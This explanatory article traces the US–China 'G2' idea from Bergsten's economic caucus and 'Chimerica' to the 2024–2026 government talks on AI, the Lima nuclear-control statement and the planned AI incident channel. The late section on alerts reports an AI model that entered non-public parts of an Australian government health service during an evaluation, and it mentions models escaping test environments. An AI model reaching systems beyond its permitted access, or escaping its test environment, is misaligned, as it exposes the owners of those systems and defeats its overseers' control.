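# The US–China G2 Idea and the Joint Management of Frontier AI

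## The original G2 and Chimerica ideas, 2004–2012

The G2, short for "Group of Two", is the idea that the United States and China should agree between themselves on major international problems before taking them to larger bodies such as the G20 or the United Nations. The name imitates the G7, the group of large industrial democracies. The American economist C. Fred Bergsten proposed the idea in the mid-2000s as a way to steer the world economy, and others soon extended it to regional conflicts and nuclear weapons. It has returned as a proposal for artificial intelligence because American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI systems, so a safety rule that either government refused would not cover a large part of the technology. US President Donald Trump has also revived the label.

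### Bergsten's argument

Bergsten, a former assistant secretary of the US Treasury, ran the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington. He first used the term "G2" for the United States and Europe. He and Caio Koch-Weser, a state secretary in the German finance ministry, wrote about transatlantic relations in *Restoring the transatlantic alliance* (2003), and the French institute Ifri described a joint proposal of theirs as a "G2" transatlantic economic caucus. Bergsten's 2004 paper on "The G-2", included in the reading list of the Munk School's *The Troubled Reality of the World's Biggest Relationship*, was also about Europe. He then applied the term to the United States and China. He later dated this version to 2004 in one text and to his 2005 book in another.

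That book, Bergsten's *The United States and the World Economy* (2005), presented China's rise as an economic superpower as one of the new facts that American policy had to face. His article "A Partnership of Equals", in the July/August 2008 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, brought the proposal to many more readers. It argued that Beijing was shirking its duties to the world economy and that Washington should offer it a share of the leadership to encourage better behaviour, according to the summary reproduced in China Economics Blog's *BERGSTEN on China's trade challenge* (2008). Bergsten thought China an awkward partner because it was still poor, only partly a market economy, and authoritarian. He also feared that it would build rival institutions on different principles if the existing ones gave it no proper place. The G2 was therefore partly an inducement, more generous than the Bush administration's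 invitation to China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in an American-led order.

Bergsten gave his most compact account of the reasoning behind the G2 in *Assessing the Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2012), a statement to a subcommittee of the Senate Banking Committee on 23 May 2012. He argued that most important global economic issues, such as exchange rates, the trade regime and climate change, cannot progress unless the United States and China agree. The one exception he allowed was financial regulation, where China did not yet have much influence. He considered the European Union a third economic superpower, but it took a common position on very few issues, and its debt crisis had weakened it further. Other countries mattered too, but even the G20 was too large to work well and needed a smaller steering committee. He therefore wanted the United States and China to agree first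 and then take their agreement to the G20, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization, all of which would keep their powers. He thought the two countries should not announce or even acknowledge this arrangement, because other governments would resent an official G2.

Even if nothing can be done without the United States and China, their agreement may not be enough. Thinking About Asia's *The G-2 Chimera* (2010), the text of a November 2009 talk at George Washington University, supports this point with figures. Adjusted for differences in prices, the American economy produced $14.2 trillion in 2008 and the Chinese $7.9 trillion, together just under a third of the world total of $69.7 trillion. The ten largest economies produced 62%, which makes a better case for a G10 than for a G2. The talk also argued that other countries might decline to follow, either because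 the two had agreed on too little to satisfy the Europeans and Japanese or because they had agreed on more than large developing countries such as India would accept.

By the time the text was revised, the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 had already tested Bergsten's ideas. After acrimonious negotiations, the United States and China reached a minimal agreement with no binding goals for developing countries and no specific emissions targets for rich ones. Bergsten's first claim held up, because the conference could not get past their disagreement. His hope that the two countries would lead held up less well, at least until their joint climate announcement of 2014.

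### Chimerica

The G2 is a recommendation about what two governments should do, while "Chimerica" describes an economy that already existed. Commentators often treated them as one idea. Niall Ferguson, a historian then at Harvard, and Moritz Schularick, an economist at the Free University of Berlin, introduced the word "Chimerica" in *'Chimerica' and the Global Asset Market Boom* (2007). It is also a pun on the chimera, the mythical beast made from parts of different animals. They asked readers to imagine China and America as a single country, with a quarter of the world's population and a third of its output, whose eastern half saves and exports while its western half borrows and consumes. Both scholars came to think this economic relationship was harmful.

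The paper set out to explain why the prices of shares, property and almost everything else had risen together since 2002. Its first step was a textbook model in which the world makes its output Y from capital K and labour L:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. In a competitive market the return on capital is then

r = α × (K/L)^(α−1)

so the return depends only on how much capital each worker has, and it rises as that amount falls. When the large Asian economies joined world markets, the global workforce roughly doubled. The newcomers brought little capital with them, and the world's stock of it grew by only about 20%. Capital per worker fell to 1.2/2, or 0.6, of its earlier level, a drop of 40%. With α at the standard value of 0.35, Ferguson and Schularick multiplied (0.35 − 1) by −0.4 and concluded that the return on capital had risen by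 26%. Their multiplication is a linear approximation, which works well for small changes, and 40% is not small. The exact formula gives 0.6^(−0.65), about 1.39, so the model really implies a rise of about 39%.

In the same model, the cost of borrowing should rise with the return on capital. Long-term interest rates around the world, after inflation, averaged 3.20% in the 1990s, so Ferguson and Schularick expected them to rise by about a quarter, to around 4%. (The exact formula gives a figure closer to 4.5%.) Instead, the rate was 2.25% from 2002 to 2006. Ferguson and Schularick attributed the boom to the gap between what companies paid to borrow and the high returns they earned on the money.

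Ferguson and Schularick attributed the low interest rates largely to the Chinese state. China's central bank bought dollars to stop its currency, the renminbi, from rising, and the government then lent most of those dollars back to America by buying US government debt. Chinese reserves grew by almost $200 billion a year, close to the entire net debt issue of the US Treasury and federal agencies, which was $220 billion in 2005 and $195 billion in 2006. Heavy buying of bonds pushes their interest rates down. The studies that Ferguson and Schularick cited estimated the effect at 0.5 to 2 percentage points. The best known gave 0.8, less than half of the roughly 1.75-point gap to be explained. Ferguson and Schularick argued that these studies predated the 2006 surge in China's trade surplus and that the true figure was "surely higher", but they offered no estimate of their own.

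Some readers doubted that the two economies had fused as closely as the name "Chimerica" suggests. The speaker at George Washington University noted that China accounted for only 12% of America's trade in 2008, and America for 13% of China's. China held $797 billion of US Treasury debt in August 2009, less than a quarter of the foreign-held total, and Japan held nearly as much as China. The speaker suggested "Chijapica" as a more accurate name. This objection weakens the idea of a single country more than it weakens the argument about interest rates, which requires only that Chinese purchases were large relative to the new debt on offer.

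By October 2009, after the financial crisis, Ferguson and Schularick wanted the arrangement dissolved. In *The End of Chimerica* (2009) they argued that cheap Chinese credit had helped to inflate the American housing bubble, although they also blamed bankers, regulators and the Federal Reserve. Without that credit, they thought, interest rates would have risen and cut the bubble short. The exchange rate remained a problem. Unit labour costs in Chinese manufacturing had fallen by about 40% since 1998, while the renminbi had risen by only about 15% against the dollar. They calculated that the currency was undervalued by between 30% and 48%. Because the Chinese government was holding it steady against the dollar, America could not regain competitiveness against China. Whenever the dollar fell, the renminbi fell with it, so Europe and Japan bore the adjustment. Ferguson and Schularick expected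 those countries to respond eventually with trade barriers.

The critics of Chimerica had a precedent for the stronger renminbi they wanted. Between 1960 and 1978, the German mark rose by almost 60% against the dollar and the Japanese yen by almost 50%, and exporters in both countries coped because their productivity was growing fast. Bergsten also wanted the renminbi to rise, and he hoped that regular talks between the US and Chinese governments would bring this about.

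### Brzezinski adds security

In January 2009 Zbigniew Brzezinski spoke in Beijing at a seminar for the thirtieth anniversary of US–China diplomatic relations. He had negotiated the opening of those relations in 1978 as President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. *China Daily* printed the speech as *Moving toward a reconciliation of civilizations* (2009). CSIS's *Zbigniew Brzezinski In the News* (2009) lists a companion article, "The Group of Two that could change the world", published in the *Financial Times* on 13 January.

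Brzezinski called for "an informal G2" that would work mostly on issues outside economics. He wanted China to take a direct part in the talks with Iran and to help settle the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. He also proposed that the two countries consult each other about India and Pakistan, and perhaps mediate informally between them. They would form a shared view of the dangers of climate change, explore a larger standby force of UN peacekeepers for collapsing states, discuss how a move toward abolishing nuclear weapons might slow their spread, and work to enlarge the G8 to fourteen or sixteen members. The two leaders would meet informally on a regular schedule to discuss world affairs as well as relations between their countries. Brzezinski insisted that the partnership was not aimed at anyone and would run parallel to America's ties with Europe and Japan.

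Bergsten was publicly delighted that Brzezinski and Ferguson wanted to take the idea beyond economics, but his reasoning is harder to extend. It rests on the two economies' weight in trade and finance, which gives Washington and Beijing no special influence over Israelis and Palestinians. The George Washington University talk called the security version the "P-2", after the "P-5", the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and described where the two governments' aims differed. Both wanted North Korea and Iran without nuclear weapons, but China also wanted the North Korean regime to survive and Iranian oil to keep flowing, and it was much less willing to use sanctions. Bergsten himself seems to have later retreated from the broader version. According to the IMF's *Leading the Way* (2022), a review of a later book of his, he still wanted the two countries to lead the world economy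 together but would now keep that leadership separate from national security and values. Any G2 for AI would have to work without that separation, since the most capable systems are both commercial products and security concerns.

### A caucus or a condominium

China specialists Elizabeth Economy and Adam Segal criticized the proposal in "The G-2 Mirage" (*Foreign Affairs*, May/June 2009). They argued that the two countries' interests and values were too mismatched for such a partnership. They wanted Washington to first coordinate its China policy with Japan, the European Union and other allies.

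Bergsten replied in a letter to the magazine, *Two's Company* (2009), that most critics had misunderstood the concept. He proposed "a caucus of the two", in which the two countries would agree beforehand so that existing institutions worked better. He rejected the phrase "dominant condominium", which means joint rule by two powers over others. In a caucus, the other members can still negotiate and refuse, and Bergsten wrote that Europe, Japan and others would have to take part in the final agreements on nearly every issue. He thought that if the United States met its allies first, China would see it as encirclement and the allies would refuse to join in.

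The distinction is real, but it only addresses the worry that the United States and China would govern third countries. Economy and Segal doubted that the two would agree in the first place. Bergsten replied to that only by repeating that there would be no recovery, trade round or climate treaty without their agreement, which is poor evidence that they could reach one.

Not everyone abroad found the caucus reassuring, either. A country excluded from the talks may have a formal right to refuse an agreement, but only after the two largest economies have settled the text. One critic, in a review published by the Rising Powers Initiative, compared Bergsten to General Patton telling an English ladies' club that the British and Americans were destined to rule the world and ought to get better acquainted. Brookings' *The United States and China* recalled that the proposal "sank like a stone in Washington"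 but caused great ferment overseas, especially in countries that would have disliked seeing it carried out.

The Chinese government also rejected the label. On 20 May 2009, after a summit with the European Union in Prague, Premier Wen Jiabao told reporters that the idea of China and the United States managing world affairs alone was "baseless and wrong" (China Daily, *Wen rejects allegation of China, US monopolizing world affairs in future*, 2009). He said that a couple of countries could not resolve all global issues and that the world was moving toward many centres of power. A paper hosted by the German institute SWP (2009) noted that talk of a G2 had worried the Europeans and that Wen's rejection helped China's relations with them.

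Wen repeated the refusal to President Barack Obama in Beijing on 18 November 2009. China Daily's *Wen: China disagrees to so-called G2* (2009) reports his three reasons: China was still a developing country with a long way to go, it pursued an independent foreign policy and would not align with any country or bloc, and all nations should decide global issues, "rather than one or two countries". But he added that US–China cooperation could play "a unique role" in building a new international order.

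Wen's denial is hard to use as evidence about Bergsten's proposal, because Bergsten had asked for an arrangement that neither side would ever acknowledge, and a denial would be expected whether or not it existed. Wen's reasons are more informative. The first two concern the burdens and the alignment that would come with the role, which a quiet caucus would bring as much as a public one. The George Washington University talk similarly described Chinese analysts as flattered to hear their country ranked beside America but reluctant to take on the duties and the resentment.

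### What the dialogue had achieved by 2012

The Strategic and Economic Dialogue was the closest thing to a working G2. It was a yearly meeting of cabinet officials from both governments that began in 2009 and replaced two narrower dialogues from the Bush years. In his 2012 statement, Bergsten called it "by far the most extensive institutionalization of the concept". He said officials were learning whom to call in the other capital, as Americans and Europeans had learned long before. He also accepted that senators would want results, and pointed to the renminbi as his example.

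By Bergsten's figures, China's currency had risen since 2005 by about 30% against those of its trading partners as a group, and by more than 40% against the dollar. China's current account surplus, the excess of what it earned abroad over what it spent there, had dropped from more than 10% of national output in 2007 to less than 3%. He concluded that the dialogue had achieved "major progress" on a central American goal. He added that China had to come to see a stronger currency as in its own interest, and that the American side had helped by making that case and warning that relations would suffer otherwise.

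The dates only partly support crediting the dialogue with the renminbi's rise. The rise of about 15% that Ferguson and Schularick recorded took place between 2005 and 2008, before the dialogue existed, though one of its predecessors was running for some of that time. China then held the currency steady during the crisis and let it rise again only in June 2010. Bergsten himself said it had been flat again for the six months before he testified. The renminbi was therefore rising for perhaps half of the dialogue's first three years. Bergsten also did not say whether he had adjusted his percentages for inflation, which matters because prices were rising faster in China than in America.

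Weaker American demand could also explain the fall in the surplus, since indebted households were buying less than before, and that alone would have cut Chinese exports. Figures in Brookings' *Rebalancing the U.S.-China Relationship* support this explanation. China's trade surplus shrank from $295 billion in 2008 to $185 billion in 2010, yet its reserves grew by $448 billion in 2010, a sign that the central bank was still buying dollars on a huge scale to hold the renminbi down. American pressure may well have mattered in June 2010 and after, but confirming that would require a record of how Chinese leaders reached the decision, rather than exchange-rate data.

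Settling the renminbi dispute, which was mainly an American grievance against China, would show that the two countries could bargain, but not that they could prepare decisions for everyone else, as a caucus is supposed to do. Bergsten raised most of this difficulty himself. The dialogue's one result of that second kind was a Chinese promise to negotiate new international rules on export finance by 2014. Bergsten thought "a true G-2" would have taken a central part in addressing the euro crisis, the most urgent global question at the time, and he wanted Washington to press China to lend the IMF at least $500 billion. He found only "fleeting references" to such matters in the official fact sheet. By his account, Lael Brainard, the Treasury's under secretary for international affairs, did not mention them at all when she reported to the House of Representatives on the dialogue a week earlier,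 in *Increasing Market Access for U.S. Financial Firms in China* (2012).

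## The first government talks on AI and the nuclear statement, 2023–2024

AI became a subject of US–China diplomacy in November 2023. Early that month, China joined the United States and 26 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The declaration set an agenda of identifying the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and building a shared scientific understanding of them. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper for Sandia National Laboratories, Camp and Bachman (2025) treat China's signature as an early sign of its willingness to engage on AI safety. In the middle of the month, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and political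 scientist Graham Allison had urged such talks a month earlier.

The two governments described this agreement differently in the summaries they published after the meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the talks were meant to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve AI safety. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among several areas for dialogue and cooperation, without mentioning risk or safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement "a modest deliverable" and noted that the Chinese text was vaguer.

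According to the Chinese account, Xi also told Biden that export controls and similar measures "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests" and asked him to lift the sanctions. Since October 2022, the United States had restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models and of the machines that make them.

### Seven hours in Geneva

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The other Chinese officials came from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator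 and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, and that both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its readout.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but gave no examples. The Chinese account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), was similarly polite about the tone but recorded a protest against American "restrictions and repression" in AI. The Chinese delegation also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, which the American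 statement did not mention. China was using a two-country meeting to argue that a far larger body should make the rules, much as Premier Wen Jiabao had done when rejecting the G2 in 2009.

The two sides neither issued nor expected a joint statement. An American official told Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, that the meeting would be an exchange of views, partly about how each country defined "risk" and "safety". The lack of a second meeting is better evidence that the talks had stalled. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi near Beijing in late August 2024. According to the Chinese readout, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*, they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentioned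 next steps on AI safety but no second round, and none took place under Biden. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that the two countries had held no formal dialogue on AI in the two years after Geneva.

### Why there was no second round

Americans have tended to blame the people China sent. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Similarly, four attendees recalled in The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials called the danger of runaway AI academic and turned to the export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that the Chinese feared a trap.

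The list of delegates only partly supports this charge. By the White House's own account, China sent officials from four bodies that deal with technology, industry or the economy, including the regulator responsible for its AI rules. But those bodies may have sent generalists, and a list of ministries does not show who spoke at the talks. The newsletter Geopolitechs concluded more narrowly from the delegation that Beijing approached the talks first as a matter of US–China relations and second as a matter of AI safety. Yang's job supports that reading, since he was responsible for relations with a region of the world rather than for a field of technology.

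Chinese commentators have blamed American policy. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, cited observers who thought that Washington's determination to compete in AI was hindering cooperation. The United States was asking China to help make AI safe while denying it the chips to build the best systems. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that warnings about dangerous AI were another way of keeping China behind, which may be what Sullivan meant by a trap. Singer notes that the Biden administration rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, under which it would have eased its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and he thinks Washington should keep rejecting such a deal.

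The two explanations are compatible. China most wanted to discuss the chip controls, the one subject on which the United States would not bargain, and it saw little urgency in the risks the Americans had come to discuss. But the chip controls cannot explain everything, because Xi complained about American technology restrictions at both Woodside and Lima and still reached an understanding on AI each time. Generally bad relations cannot explain everything either, since the two countries' military and counternarcotics talks continued through 2024.

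Bureaucracy would probably have limited a second round even if both governments had wanted one. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people in both governments who know how to test AI models are often not the ones with authority. Sullivan told The Times that he had advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". Washington is therefore at least partly responsible for the silence after January 2025.

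### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which promoted "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development. Camp and Bachman record that 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. In July the United States supported a Chinese resolution on closing the gap between rich and poor countries in the use of AI, and China's ambassador publicly thanked the Americans for their "positive role".

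Each government wrote a resolution on its own preferred theme and then co-sponsored the other's. This was parallel diplomacy, whereas Bergsten's caucus would have required a common position first. General Assembly resolutions are also not binding, so supporting one commits a government to little. Still, the exchange showed that each government could publicly endorse the other's language on AI, a few months before they did so on a much more sensitive subject.

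### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* printed beside the American one, used the same words except that the presidents "stressed" the need. Some later accounts make the agreement sound more formal than it was. Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that Biden and Xi "signed an agreement", but the two governments published separate summaries, and neither mentions a signature.

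According to the American readout, the leaders also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's readout omitted this, but its foreign ministry published a nearly identical sentence the next day in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), so the omission does not seem to reflect a disagreement. The wording drew on positions each country already held. The United States, Britain and France had committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022. Chinese officials had called for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military technology while declining to sign an American-backed text on military AI, as Camp and Bachman recount.

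The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention AI, and would also rule out a simple automatic trigger. It leaves out the early-warning systems that detect an attack and the decision-support software that assesses it and recommends a response. It also leaves out conventional weapons, although an autonomous drone or ship could start the fighting that leads to a nuclear crisis. The sentence on military AI is broad enough to cover all of these, but neither government defined "prudent and responsible" or the nuclear sentence's "human control".

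Suppose an AI system monitoring satellite and radar data mistakes harmless signals for incoming missiles and reports a strike. Another program recommends launching before the missiles land. The president has only minutes to respond, has no other source of information as fast, and orders a launch. Since a human made the decision, neither the false warning nor the launch would breach the Lima statement.

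The system could cause this even if it were very accurate. In an example with invented numbers, it never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, while a real attack comes on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over 10,000 days it would give about ten false alarms and one true one. It would be right on 99.9% of days, but a president who knew only that figure would be far too ready to believe an alarm, because about 91% of the alarms would be false.

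Human control still offers some protection here, because a person can doubt a warning. But that person needs time and a separate source of information, and the Lima statement guarantees neither. A rule for the earlier stages might require confirmation from a separate sensor, or a call to the other government, before any response. Sullivan (2026) warns in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that military AI is "shortening decision loops", which would leave less time for such checks.

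Neither country can verify that the other is complying. Sullivan points out that algorithms are much harder to inspect than missiles and warheads, which can be counted. An inspector could find an officer at every launch console and still not know whether the officers exercised any judgement or simply approved what the software recommended. The statement is also not a treaty, so it has no legal force, and it sets no penalty for breaking it.

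### A cheap promise or a first norm

The statement arguably required almost no concessions. For the United States, it repeated a two-year-old policy. Leaders already have strong reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons, and a promise to do what they would do anyway does not change their behaviour. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of the weapons to AI, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

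China, though, had never made such a statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). RSIS (2024), a Singaporean institute, noted that an American official had publicly urged Beijing to make one that May. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had more recently refused to endorse a Seoul conference text ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain the change, but answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

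In his later essay, Sullivan argued that the sentence was harder to get than it looks. He wrote that it took more than a year to negotiate because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. His account is good evidence that China made a diplomatic concession, but weaker evidence that the sentence makes anyone safer, since a long negotiation may only reflect how little the two sides trust each other.

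The timing gives the statement some value as a norm. RSIS cited an estimate that China's arsenal had grown from 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 by January 2024, compared with 3,708 for the United States. A government can more easily accept a limit on automation while its force is still expanding than after its commanders depend on the software. The statement also gave later negotiators agreed words to build on. Sullivan defended it on that ground in Lima, saying "you need to start somewhere". He admitted, however, that he had no assurance that the Trump administration would carry it forward. The two governments did not agree to resume talks on AI until Trump visited China in May 2026, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

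## The return of the G2 label and the AI summits, 2025–2026

The label "G2" came back before the AI talks did. On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi in Busan, South Korea, Trump posted "THE G2 WILL BE CONVENING SHORTLY!" On 1 November he called the event "My G2 meeting" and predicted "everlasting peace and success". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth echoed both phrases the same day, according to the encyclopedia article *Group of Two*. Trump advertised the arrangement, which Bergsten had wanted kept quiet, but he seems to have meant less by it. In his posts he used "G2" for a meeting that had gone well for both countries, and he did not suggest that the two would prepare decisions for the G20 or any other body.

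Official Chinese accounts use a different phrase. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) describes the two countries as building "a constructive relationship of strategic stability based on respect, fairness and reciprocity". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) uses almost the same wording but leaves out "respect". Neither version gives the two countries a role in managing other countries' affairs.

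Beijing in effect responded to the idea of a G2 for AI on 28 September 2026, when a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether US–China talks would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo said China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese officials had taken the same position in Geneva in 2024, although the political scientist Zheng Yongnian has since called for a formal G2.

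Xi's travel plans suggested more interest in two-country diplomacy than Guo's answer did. That September, Xi flew straight to Washington while the UN General Assembly was meeting in New York. *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), interprets the choice as a strong signal of how much Xi valued direct talks.

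### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. AI was on the agenda partly because officials had begun to worry about what hackers could do with it. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model". Analysts' concerns included a criminal or terrorist group using a frontier model to disrupt the global financial system, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

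After the first day of talks, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". As Fudan University points out, this moved the subject away from military rivalry and toward a threat both governments could accept as shared. Neither would have to limit its own armed forces or spies.

The protocol would still burden China more than the United States. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone, including non-state actors, to download, whereas the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs without releasing them. Taken literally, Bessent's aim would require Chinese companies to stop publishing their most powerful models. Nothing in Guo's account of the summit suggests that Beijing had accepted that.

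Trump and Xi did not sign an AI safety pact in Beijing, contrary to some reports. On 19 May, according to Xinhua, Guo said only that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue. Bessent described his protocol in the future tense, and Trump said on the flight home that the leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Ten days after the summit, neither government had fully disclosed the dialogue's agenda or arrangements.

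The two sides also gave different reasons for talking. Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and he wanted to put American values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Guo spoke of two leading powers improving AI governance for everyone's benefit. Asia Times (2026) reported that by July, Chinese state media and commentators were claiming that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared falling behind.

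Fudan University disputed the size of the American lead, citing a Stanford report in which the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on the Arena benchmark in March 2026. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so the gap in hacking, the skill that had prompted the talks, could have been much wider.

American officials played down the chip controls. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said they were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump first said the controls had not come up, then said they had. During the visit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each, or roughly 750,000 in all. Nvidia had delivered none by late May. The American rules required that the US government receive a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for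 testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering.

### Washington, September 2026

The first AI talks under Trump took place the weekend before Xi's visit, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations between the two governments. China's Commerce Ministry called them the "first dialogue" on AI under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The lead trade negotiators, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, were now in charge of the subject, whereas the Geneva talks had been run mainly by diplomats and security officials.

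Fudan University said the change was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. SIPRI credited the stronger presence of trade officials and company executives with making the summits' discussion of AI more concrete. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks, and Fudan University expected those talks to lean toward export controls, which Washington had refused to bargain over in 2024.

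Trump and Xi met in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes on 24 September. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese readout, in which Xi said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that "AI must be kept under human control". According to the same readout, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen their cooperation on it.

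In public, Trump had sounded much less interested in new safeguards. Hours before the meeting, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). He also claimed that China agreed with leaving AI alone, which is hard to reconcile with Xi's call for joint prevention. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

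The White House published the written results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The fact sheet, which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two governments would "exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange was due by November. The governments would also set up a direct channel for AI incidents.

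China's Foreign Ministry announced a dialogue with the same purpose and timetable. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments also confirmed the incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. These commitments are better supported than anything else from the three summits because each side put them on record. The two governments' accounts differ mainly over the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese ministry called the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Chinese officials still say "AI".

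Washington and Beijing also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Trump administration is willing to reach agreements with China, as in Bergsten's caucus, but not to take them to a wider body. China wants the wider body to do the main work and treats talks with Washington as a supplement.

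### How an alert would pass between the governments

In Bessent's description, either government could quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. For that to work, someone, probably an AI company or the victim of an attack, would have to notice the incident and tell the government. Officials would then have to decide that it was serious enough to report, and send a message to the other capital. Officials there would have to judge whether the message was true, find people who understood it, and choose a response.

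The two governments have agreed that there should be a channel for alerts. Public statements do not settle which incidents would call for an alert, who would staff the channel or what a government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give.

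An incident in June 2026 shows why the reporting threshold matters. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials might have thought the accident too minor to report, since no patient data seemed to be affected. Chinese officials would have seen an American system inside a government network, and at first they could not have distinguished the intrusion from espionage.

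A quick message could prevent that mistake, which is the best argument for the channel. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. But a government that had ordered the intrusion could send the same apology. The sender might have to share technical records to be believed, and those could reveal how its models or defences work. The actual case also shows a limit of any two-country arrangement, because Australia, the country affected, would not be included in the channel.

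The two sides may have different incidents in mind. In the talks before the summit, the American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), focused more on models that escape or go out of control. Many events would fit both descriptions, but some would fit only one. A gang that attacked a bank using a model fully under its control might threaten national security, while a model that slipped out of a test environment and did no damage would be a loss of control but perhaps not a national security threat.

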